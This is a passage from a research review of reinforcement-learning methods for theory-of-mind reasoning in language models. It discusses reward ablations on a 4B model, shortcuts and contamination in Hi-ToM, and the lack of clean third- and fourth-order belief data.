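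The 4B results are better evidence for rewarding steps. Removing the length reward lowers the score by 1.8 points, compared with 7.3 for the content reward and 9.7 for the structure reward. Training with the outcome reward alone left this model slightly worse on Hi-ToM than before, so the step rewards may be why training on another dataset helped it rather than hurt it. Part of this gain could still come from the content reward favoring short traces and right answers.

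The Hi-ToM shortcut is less of a problem for these comparisons than for Lu and colleagues' results. A model learns a dataset's shortcut because training repeatedly rewards responses that follow it. Social-R1's models got no reward for answering Hi-ToM questions, so training did not directly teach them to prefer the location where the first person left. The same argument applies to Zhong and colleagues' 9-point gain on ExploreToM after training on OpenToM.

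This argument is limited because a model can carry over a shortcut from a similar dataset, as Lu and colleagues' models may have done on ToMi. Hi-ToM has also been public since 2023, so a model could have seen its stories before any of this training, though that would affect the untrained model too. A high score on Hi-ToM doesn't show that a model can track four nested beliefs, because many of the questions don't require it. The overall score combines orders zero to four, so Social-R1's gains on it don't establish an improvement at the higher orders in particular.

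### Beyond the second order

Zhong and colleagues stopped at second-order questions because, they write, all the available higher-order data contained heavy shortcuts. The experiments with the most trustworthy data therefore cover only two orders, and the strong fourth-order results come from a dataset that simple rules can largely solve.

It is unclear whether newer data has closed this gap. One candidate is *ToM-Synth* (Hou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents 6,912 "structured social units" for scaling robust theory of mind. To close the gap, a dataset would need third- and fourth-order questions that pass an audit like Zhong and colleagues', and stories in which later events keep changing the belief in question. For example, Ben would come back and see the key in the box together with Anna before she leaves. A model would need more correct steps as such stories got longer, so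 any advantage from rewarding those steps should also grow.
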